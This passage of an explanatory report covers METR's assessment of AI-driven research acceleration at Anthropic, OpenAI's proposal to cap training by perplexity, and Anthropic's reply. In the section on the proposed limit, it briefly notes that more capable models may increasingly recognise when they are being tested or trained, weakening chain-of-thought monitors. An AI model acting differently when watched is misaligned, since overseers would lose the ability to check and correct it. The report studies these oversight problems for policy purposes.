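This was more than METR had expected, but it had limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked nor was allowed to test the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa. In that respect the second round gave METR less than the first, in which it had used internal models. The arrangement also does not fully meet Hobbhahn's demand, since an evaluator who works from the developer's scores inherits any mistakes in the developer's elicitation. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

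On 15 October, two weeks before the round ended, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as Amodei had promised in September. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than they used to, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing research work. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times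 as fast.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In its main analysis, METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. This means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old rate, in the past year.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
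|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the imprecision in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

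Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The newer unreleased models continued the faster trend, which makes a lasting change in pace more plausible than a one-time jump. METR could date each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it. Outsiders normally wouldn't know that date or the model's scores.

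According to AP's (2026) summary of the finding, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's own statement is narrower and covers only well-specified tasks. A model can get much better at problems that a program can grade without improving as much at choosing which experiment to run next.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The pace could have risen for reasons other than AI, such as faster growth in Anthropic's computing power or the hiring of more researchers. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, AI contributed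 0.8 of the added 1.0, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called the 80% a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

Interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher said that staff now test many more ideas, including some they would once have skipped because the experiment took a day or two to set up. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, staff said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who prepares ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for computers to run them, and none of the experiments may succeed.

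Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to reconcile a twelvefold gain for researchers with a twofold gain for models. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Suppose training computation and better algorithms each contributed half of the old growth in effective compute. If the total doubles while training computation grows as before, then the algorithms' contribution has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5. It triples. If algorithms contributed two thirds of the old growth, theirs has to rise 2.5 times.
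2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computation for experiments doesn't grow any faster, progress rises with the square root of the work done. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra guesses, it might have to be about tenfold.

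This comes close to the polls, but the agreement may be luck, because the answer is very sensitive to the second step. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers need to work about 6 times as fast if the exponent on their work is 0.5, under 4 times as fast if it is 0.7, and about 21 times as fast if it is 0.3. The calculation shows that the polls' figure and METR's estimate can both be true, so the polls alone are not a sign that METR's estimate was far too low, but it does not show that researchers really work ten times as fast.

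### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

According to Cotra's summary, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A model reaches it when Anthropic sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In a filing for its public share sale, made in the same week as METR's publication, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

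Anthropic's threshold is a multiple of its own past pace, which leaves room for long disputes about whether the company has reached it. The evidence is close enough to the threshold that the choice of baseline could decide the answer. METR used Anthropic's average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, which may have included a relatively slow stretch, while Anthropic's rule uses the fastest sustained rate. If that rate were 20% above METR's baseline, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6, well short of the threshold. However, METR's figures are uncertain enough that the ratio could be above two on either baseline.

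### What Anthropic redacted

Under the terms of the second round, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they freely shared their highest-level conclusions about risk but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. They include a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

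These terms are better for readers than the older ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But when a developer holds a veto, the public may see only the reviews it allows. If the evaluator may announce a redaction, readers at least know that something is missing and where.

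Readers can compare METR's account of the trend with the published scores of released models and judge how far the result depends on the choice of analysis, but they cannot check the scores of undisclosed models or METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. Since the benchmark evidence alone is compatible with anything from 1.1 to 2.9, METR's preference for a figure near two rests partly on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

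Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, Mowshowitz notes, and this is the part that matters most for forecasts. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation fails if a shortage of computing power or good ideas soon slows research down, and the public cannot see how thoroughly METR ruled this out.

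Anthropic told METR that it had redacted confidential details that might help rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish made the same argument in public, though he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The argument is reasonable. If the evidence explains how Anthropic doubled its pace, publishing it could help rivals do the same, which would defeat the purpose of an assessment meant to inform a slowdown. But the same details are also very valuable commercially, and a company that cared only about its lead would redact them too, so outsiders cannot infer Anthropic's motive from the redactions alone.

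In September, before METR published its assessment, Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for an AI company to hire friendly ones. Cotra also argued that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public, because they are reluctant to share technical details in private for legal and social reasons. Cotra thinks that talk of "verifying" companies' claims is premature, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra's example of good practice is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR withheld its prompts and code, but Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as someone who had worked on them. Readers of the Anthropic assessment are much less able to interpret its findings.

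Congress could use its legal powers to see more. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to read METR's full version. Rival developers would not learn the details unless someone leaked them. But legislators would need expert help, because much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and even METR's and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to interpret it as a whole.

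## November 2026: OpenAI's proposal to limit development by perplexity

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace rested partly on non-public evidence. Less than three weeks later, on 22 November, OpenAI published figures showing how well its base models since GPT-3.5 predict text. In the accompanying essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed that frontier developers use this measure, called perplexity, to agree on limits. In September, Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown, but as Cornelißen points out in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), nobody had yet said how to measure the pace.

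Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in a while", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

### From compression to general ability

Pachocki thinks the techniques behind AI's various skills mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to compress a very large body of text. He writes that from a distance, AI may look like ordinary software, with a different technique behind each skill.

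Compressing text and predicting it are mathematically equivalent. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model. The sender can encode each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and one with a probability of 12.5% takes three. The receiver runs the model to decode the message. A million tokens would take up about 179 kilobytes at GPT-3.5's published loss of 0.99, and about 137 kilobytes at 0.76, the loss of one of OpenAI's newer models.

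The argument is that better compression eventually requires more ability. A weak model can save many bits by learning spelling and common phrases, but after that, further savings have to come from harder patterns. A model can better predict the last line of a calculation if it can do the calculation, and the next line of a program if it can follow what the program is for. Nobody has to choose these skills in advance. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Manheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki describes progress on compression as the main way that surprising new capabilities emerge. On this argument, a measure based on perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence.

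This last step is the least certain, because a model can also save bits by memorising facts or learning which variable names a company's programmers prefer, and neither makes it better at reasoning. Mathematically, a lower loss always means better compression, but whether better compression brings important new abilities is an empirical question, on which Pachocki's evidence is OpenAI's own record.

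### The published losses

The table gives Cornelißen's summary of the losses and the abilities that Pachocki links to them. The perplexities assume natural logarithms, as in Raschka's explanation of the scale of OpenAI's chart. If the logarithms were to base 2, a loss of 0.99 would mean a perplexity of 1.99 instead of 2.69.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Geometric mean of the probabilities on the right tokens | Linked abilities |
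|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning, from which reasoning models developed |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
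| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, which Pachocki cannot name |

The mathematical results seem to have impressed Pachocki most. Soon after OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems began to appear one after another in a single thread on the company's messaging system. He thinks AI could speed up its own development in a similar way as soon as 2027, a warning also reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring can keep up.

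Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the published losses, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in a little under five months and 0.68 in about six. At the older rate, this would take about 2.7 and 3.6 years, respectively. The newer rate rests on less than a year of data, but if it continues, companies have only months to negotiate a limit before the models that Pachocki is worried about arrive.

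### How much the curve proves

OpenAI measured every model on its private code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. OpenAI also admits that the sample is small.

The philosopher Toby Ord questioned whether the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. One concern is that developers now train their models more heavily on code, so newer models might improve faster on code than on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and Ivanov concluded that choosing code probably doesn't matter much. This gives some reassurance about OpenAI's curve, but OpenAI may have changed its training data more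 than these developers did.

A change of tokenizer may also distort the scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and OpenAI introduced another with GPT-4o in 2024. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published scores may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score about 1.01 instead of 0.91, because the same total loss would be spread over fewer tokens. A change in 2024 can't explain why loss fell faster in 2026, but it could make earlier progress look too small and the acceleration too large.

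Even if the losses are exactly right, the abilities listed beside them are what OpenAI saw after training each model. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commented, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pretraining loss also doesn't always match ability. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4 almost three years earlier, but reasoning and other post-training had made it far more capable. Pachocki's record supports the claim that a large fall in loss tends to bring new abilities. It gives little support to a forecast that a particular ability will arrive at a particular loss, and he doesn't make one.

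### The proposed limit

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. The industry would first agree on a measurement that works at every company, a limit on that measurement, and what developers would have to achieve before crossing it. Once they had achieved that, they would set the next limit.

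His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. As loss falls and models become more capable, he expects current methods of checking their alignment to work less well, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested or trained. A limit would give researchers time to build better tools before they had to rely on them.

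Pachocki also wants frontier developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and to look for flaws in the safety cases for them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. He wants this done by the time anyone first uses such a model, so it would have to cover internal use as well as public release.

The proposal leaves out most of what companies would need to know in order to comply:

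- Pachocki does not name a level for the first limit. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is where he expects new abilities. A limit of 0.75 would stop a developer before that range, while a limit of 0.68 would let it go all the way through.
- He gives an example of a milestone but no standard for meeting it. A new monitor might catch 90% of deliberately planted misbehaviour or 99.9%, and he doesn't say which would be enough or who would judge.
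- There is no start date. At the rate of progress since February 2026, a year of negotiation would allow loss to fall by another 0.156, far more than the distance from 0.76 to 0.68.
- He does not say who would verify the scores. In Kaplan's reading, each company would adopt the limits and commit to them individually. Outsiders would then need access to a company's models, or would have to trust its figures.
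- He sets no penalty for crossing the limit, and doesn't say whether companies that had stayed below it would still be bound.

OpenAI employees, including Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, soon said the company was not making a specific proposal. Altman hoped a discussion of perplexity would further the goals of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories had agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Leaving the details open makes sense if OpenAI wants its competitors to help choose them, since competitors might reject a level that OpenAI picked to suit itself. But until someone settles the details, OpenAI can support common limits without changing its plans. The essay that Altman and Brockman published eight days later also left the level, the verifier and the penalty open.

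Neither essay settles what OpenAI would do if its competitors refused. Stanciuc notes that Altman had said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. On that principle, OpenAI could set its own limit and announce it immediately, at the risk of falling behind.

Zach Stein-Perlman raised a harder problem with the milestone in a comment on Manheim's post. Stein-Perlman thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If so, developers would have to stay below the limit for a long time or accept weaker evidence, and commercial pressure would push them towards the weaker evidence. The objection applies to any agreement that ends when developers demonstrate safety, whatever they use to measure capability.

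Stein-Perlman also thinks that an agreement should restrict AI research as well as the models that companies train. Researchers could keep inventing more efficient methods while the limit was in force. If they made training three times as efficient during that time, the first run after the limit was lifted could use all of that improvement at once. A thief who stole the methods could also use them without obeying the limit. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computation that companies use or require delays before deployment. Manheim would first stop all training until companies had agreed on rules.

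### Advantages of loss as a measure

Developers can measure loss throughout pretraining, so they would know when a run was nearing a limit. If the agreed limit were 0.70 and a run had reached 0.72, staff could stop in time. They might even know before starting the run that it would cross the limit, because OpenAI showed with GPT-4 that a developer can forecast the final loss from much smaller models. Kaplan, who has reservations about basing a limit on loss, still calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

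Loss also falls more smoothly than many task scores rise. Scores on three-digit addition jumped between two GPT-3 models, but by the 2020 scaling law, loss would have fallen gradually between them, by only about 12%. A limit based on loss could therefore stop a developer partway, while one based on the addition test might not take effect until the model had almost learned to add. However, developers could not tell from the loss that the model was about to learn addition.

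An international agreement based on a benchmark might also need renegotiating whenever models became too capable for the test to measure. Cornelißen reports that Pachocki values perplexity partly because OpenAI has used the same scale for years while benchmarks were introduced and replaced.

A limit based on loss would cover models that fall below the compute cutoffs in California and New York only because they were trained more efficiently. It would treat two models with the same loss alike, even if one took a third as much computation to train. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, commenting in a personal capacity, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing. Tenobrus still considered it much better than computation alone, because efficiency gains account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Mowshowitz quotes this comment and one from Cotra,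 who called perplexity a natural measure for many possible schemes.

The measure would also keep working if AI took over more of the research, because loss reflects improvements in pretraining whether people or AI systems found them. An agreement that counted researchers or their working hours would miss the improvements that AI systems found.

A limit on loss also does not require anyone to know in advance which ability will be dangerous. Pachocki says that developers may not yet be testing for the abilities he expects between 0.68 and 0.70. A dangerous-capability evaluation can detect only what its designers thought to look for, whereas a limit on loss would hold back known and unknown abilities together. It would also hold back useful abilities. A model that had become much better at medicine and no better at hacking might reach the limit just as soon as one that had improved at both.

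### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Perplexity does not show which abilities a model has gained. Pachocki's case depends on a falling loss continuing to bring new abilities, as it has at OpenAI. But in January 2026, Cornelißen notes, Google DeepMind researchers showed that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the better one.

He also concedes that perplexity does not capture the gains from teaching a model to reason at length. The phrase "and other measurements" allows for a second measure that would, but he does not say what it should be.

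Nobody knows how low loss can go, either. Any text contains some things that even a perfect reader couldn't predict, such as a randomly generated password in a configuration file, so loss has a floor above zero. On OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only about 17% if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki warns that close to the floor, small improvements in the score could correspond to large jumps in ability. Evenly spaced limits might therefore allow bigger and bigger jumps from one limit to the next.

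### Counting tokens

Pachocki concedes the remaining weakness, that companies' scores are not directly comparable. Manheim explained one reason on the day the essay appeared. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's does, which lowers the average loss per token of Anthropic's models even if they predict the text no better.

Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 nats on the same 1,000-byte text. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The models predict this text equally well, but the usual score makes the second model look much better.

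| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the text | 200 nats | 200 nats |
| Tokens in the text | 200 | 250 |
| Loss per token | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Perplexity per token | 2.72 | 2.23 |
| Bytes in the text | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loss per byte | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The false difference of 0.2 per token is about as large as the improvement that OpenAI reported between GPT-3.5 and its models just below 0.8. If companies agreed on a limit of 0.8 per token, development of Model B would have to stop while development of Model A could continue, even though both models predict this text equally well. In practice, Anthropic would seem closer to the limit than OpenAI.

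Dividing by bytes removes the difference because a text has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer is used. The loss per byte is the loss per token divided by the average number of bytes per token. Model A's tokens average five bytes, so its score is 1.0/5 = 0.2. Model B's average four, so its score is 0.8/4 = 0.2. A company near the limit also could not get further from it just by switching to longer tokens, because that would raise the loss per token but leave the loss per byte unchanged.

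OpenAI's Yo Shavit, along with Barak and Achiam, replied that adjusting for this would not be hard. They are right about the arithmetic, and Manheim accepts that the essay's wording allows it. He still objects to how OpenAI opened the negotiation, because he thinks a company trying in good faith to agree on a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. That is a reasonable complaint about an opening offer, particularly when the unadjusted measure happens to favour the company making it, but it is no reason to reject a limit based on loss per byte.

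### Different test texts

Counting bytes helps only if both models are tested on the same text. Code is much easier to predict than a novel or a news report because it repeats standard phrases and formats. The same model might score 0.2 nats per byte on a company's code and 0.6 on a collection of essays. If OpenAI reported the first number and a competitor with an equally good model reported the second, OpenAI would seem far ahead.

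Running every company's models on OpenAI's code would not make the comparison fair either. If OpenAI trains its models on other parts of its codebase, they will have learned its naming habits and internal tools, which would be new to a competitor's model, even if the test sample was held out. The companies would also have to agree on how much of the preceding text a model is given, since a model can usually predict the rest of a long file better when it has the start.

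One solution would be for an independent organisation to collect new text from many sources, keep it private, and score every company's models on it. Ivanov's tests show that part of this is practical for models with public weights. He adjusted the scores for differences between tokenizers and used three mixtures of three datasets each. Scores on the mixtures agreed more consistently than scores on individual datasets, which suggests that a broad collection would be fairer than any one company's text. The organisation would have to keep replacing the text, because text that was new when one model was trained may be in the next model's training data. For unreleased models, a company would have to let the organisation run its test inside the company or give it the probabilities to check.

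Mowshowitz thinks the first published numbers need not be comparable between companies, because each company's own trend matters most at first. He called on Anthropic and Google to publish their numbers, and Anthropic did so on 4 December. Separate trends can show whether each developer is speeding up, but checking whether two developers have reached the same limit would still require a common text or a reliable way to convert one company's scores into another's.

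## December 2026: Anthropic's reply and the evidence on what perplexity misses

On 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published its own loss curve. In the accompanying post, Kaplan thanks Pachocki for sharing OpenAI's figures and agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he argues that a limit based on pretraining loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to get around, and might push companies towards a more dangerous kind of training.

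### Anthropic's loss curve

The curve begins with Claude 1 and ends with three models that Anthropic has not released. The table gives some of the values that 机器之心 lists, with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability where the outlet reports them.

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | Not reported |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | Not reported |
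| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2, the strongest released model | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

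Kaplan confirms that the model with the lowest loss is the most capable one Anthropic uses internally. It scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on the index, a bigger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loss fell by about 0.018 a year. Mythos Preview also scored 0.250 in April 2026, and from then until November loss fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year, 2.4 times as fast. This rough comparison uses only a few points and probably exaggerates the change, because the last model is internal and the public would normally not hear about it until later.

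Nobody can tell from the two companies' curves which one has the better base models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Claude 1's reported loss, 0.313, is far lower than the 0.761 reported for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although Claude 1 is more than three years older. Averaging over bytes instead of tokens could by itself produce a gap of about this size.

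The shapes of the curves are easier to compare. Both fell slowly for years and then much faster in 2026, so the bend in OpenAI's curve is less likely to have come only from how OpenAI measured it. Even so, OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration does not mean that its pretraining sped up three times as much as Anthropic's, because how steeply a curve falls depends partly on how much of the text was predictable to begin with.

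A formula for converting one company's scores into the other's would be hard to keep up to date. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the pretraining data and the tokenizer determine how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another, while model size and training settings matter much less. The formula would therefore need reworking whenever either company changed its data or its tokenizer. The alternative is one shared dataset for testing every company's models, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could build fairly easily.

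### How the capability index works

To make his case, Kaplan needs another measure of capability to compare with loss. He uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the combined benchmark score that METR also used to estimate Anthropic's pace.

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who had taken different exams. In its usual form, it gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a, and assumes that

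expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known results. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50% on it, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 130 should score 12%. Because models and benchmarks share a scale, a model can receive a score without taking every test, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method. Developers can also add harder benchmarks as the old ones become too easy.

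They have to keep doing so because the formula becomes very sensitive near the top of a benchmark. With the same slope, a model that scores 99% has an ability of about 196, and one that scores 99.5% has an ability of about 203. Half a percentage point there makes as much difference as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's November model.

Anthropic copied Epoch's method and added its own tests. According to the companion notes, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. For instance, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on Anthropic's index and 164 on Epoch's, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166.

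Anthropic's comparisons with OpenAI also favour Claude somewhat, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but could test OpenAI's only in the configurations available to the public. This matters less for the argument about loss, which relies mostly on comparisons between models from the same company.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

In the next table, the losses come from each company's own curve, and all the scores come from Anthropic's index. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for an update that Anthropic released between 3.5 and 3.7.

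| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models gained about 10 points with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss fell by only 0.002. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out that a speed limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

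A similar reversal appears among Anthropic's recent models, though the press accounts do not mention it. The unreleased model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower on the index. A loss limit of 0.240 would have blocked the August model and allowed Opus 5.5.

In a passage that Faisal quotes, Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a low loss will probably be capable once the company has finished training it, but a model with a higher loss may be just as capable. An agreement meant to keep capability below some level needs an upper bound, which loss doesn't provide.

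Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity leaves out gains from reasoning, and he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's point does not refute the proposal. Kaplan adds an estimate of how large the omission is and evidence that it can change which of two models a limit stops first.

Loss can also suggest a bigger speed-up than capability measures show. According to 机器之心's summary, METR's analysis of OpenAI's curve found that loss has been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, but the capability index has not sped up by nearly as much. A government that watched only loss would have underestimated progress in 2024 and 2025, and might have overestimated how much it sped up in 2026.

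Equal gains on the index may also differ in value depending on the kind of training that produced them. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information a model can learn from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. Late in pretraining, each token still provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning on a task that ends only in success or failure, the model gets at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt may take 10,000 to a million tokens. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, pretraining provides about 30,000 times as much information per token.

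The essay's hypothesis is that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks developers choose, without the wide range of unplanned abilities that came with earlier increases in pretraining. Developers often choose tasks that resemble benchmarks, so if the hypothesis is right, a benchmark index exaggerates how much general ability a model like o3 gained. A limit on loss would then restrain more of the surprising progress that worries Pachocki than the table suggests. But the essay gives only upper bounds on how much a model could learn, and, as the essay notes, learning whether an attempt succeeded can be far more useful than learning the exact wording of an internet comment.

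### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

GPT-4o and o3 come from the period when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, so their 22-point gap could have been a one-time gain. Ivanov used open-weight models to estimate how fast capability keeps rising when perplexity stays the same. Ivanov's tests of those models on code and other text are also relevant to OpenAI's choice of dataset.

The study took every reasoning model that had a score on Epoch's public index and a base model available to test, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the equation

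index score = b₀ + b₁ × loss + b₂ × release date

The coefficient b₂, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so b₂ equals 52% of their yearly improvement, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

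If the same ratio held for the companies that adopted a limit, capping perplexity would roughly halve their pace. The table below shows what that would mean in time.

| Pace that remains | Time needed for a year of normal progress | Delay gained from a one-year limit | Length of limit needed to gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 34 months | 8 months | 1.5 years |
| 52% | 23 months | 6 months | 2.1 years |
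| 75% | 16 months | 3 months | 4 years |

In September, Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment research. On the central estimate, a limit on loss would have to last two to four years to provide that time. Even that assumes companies would not use pretraining methods they had invented during the limit to catch up as soon as it ended.

Ivanov calls it "far from given" that the result applies to closed models such as Claude and GPT. One reason is that none of the 19 models came from a company under a limit. If OpenAI could not train a better base model, it would presumably move staff and computing power into reinforcement learning, and progress there would speed up. Ivanov therefore treats halving the pace as the most a limit could achieve.

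Larsen and his co-authors also find a worse case plausible, in which existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. That researcher could then build smarter systems despite the limit. The error could also go the other way, since developers might use up the easy gains on a fixed base model and slow down further. Larsen and his co-authors say it is unclear how far post-training can go without better pretraining.

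Open-weight developers may also differ from the leading companies in how they improve their models. Some train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so their gains at a fixed perplexity may partly reflect progress other developers made first. The study is small. When Ivanov looked at models from only one developer, the estimate moved more, though its margin of error still included 52%. The equation also cannot separate better post-training from better pretraining data that leaves loss unchanged.

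Ivanov thinks halving the pace is better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount, so he does not see the result as a reason to reject the proposal. Larsen and his co-authors see it as a reason to add further limits.

### Making the loss look worse

Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A limit would give companies a reason to make their loss look worse than it is, which they haven't had before. Kaplan thinks doing so would do almost no harm to their business, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss.

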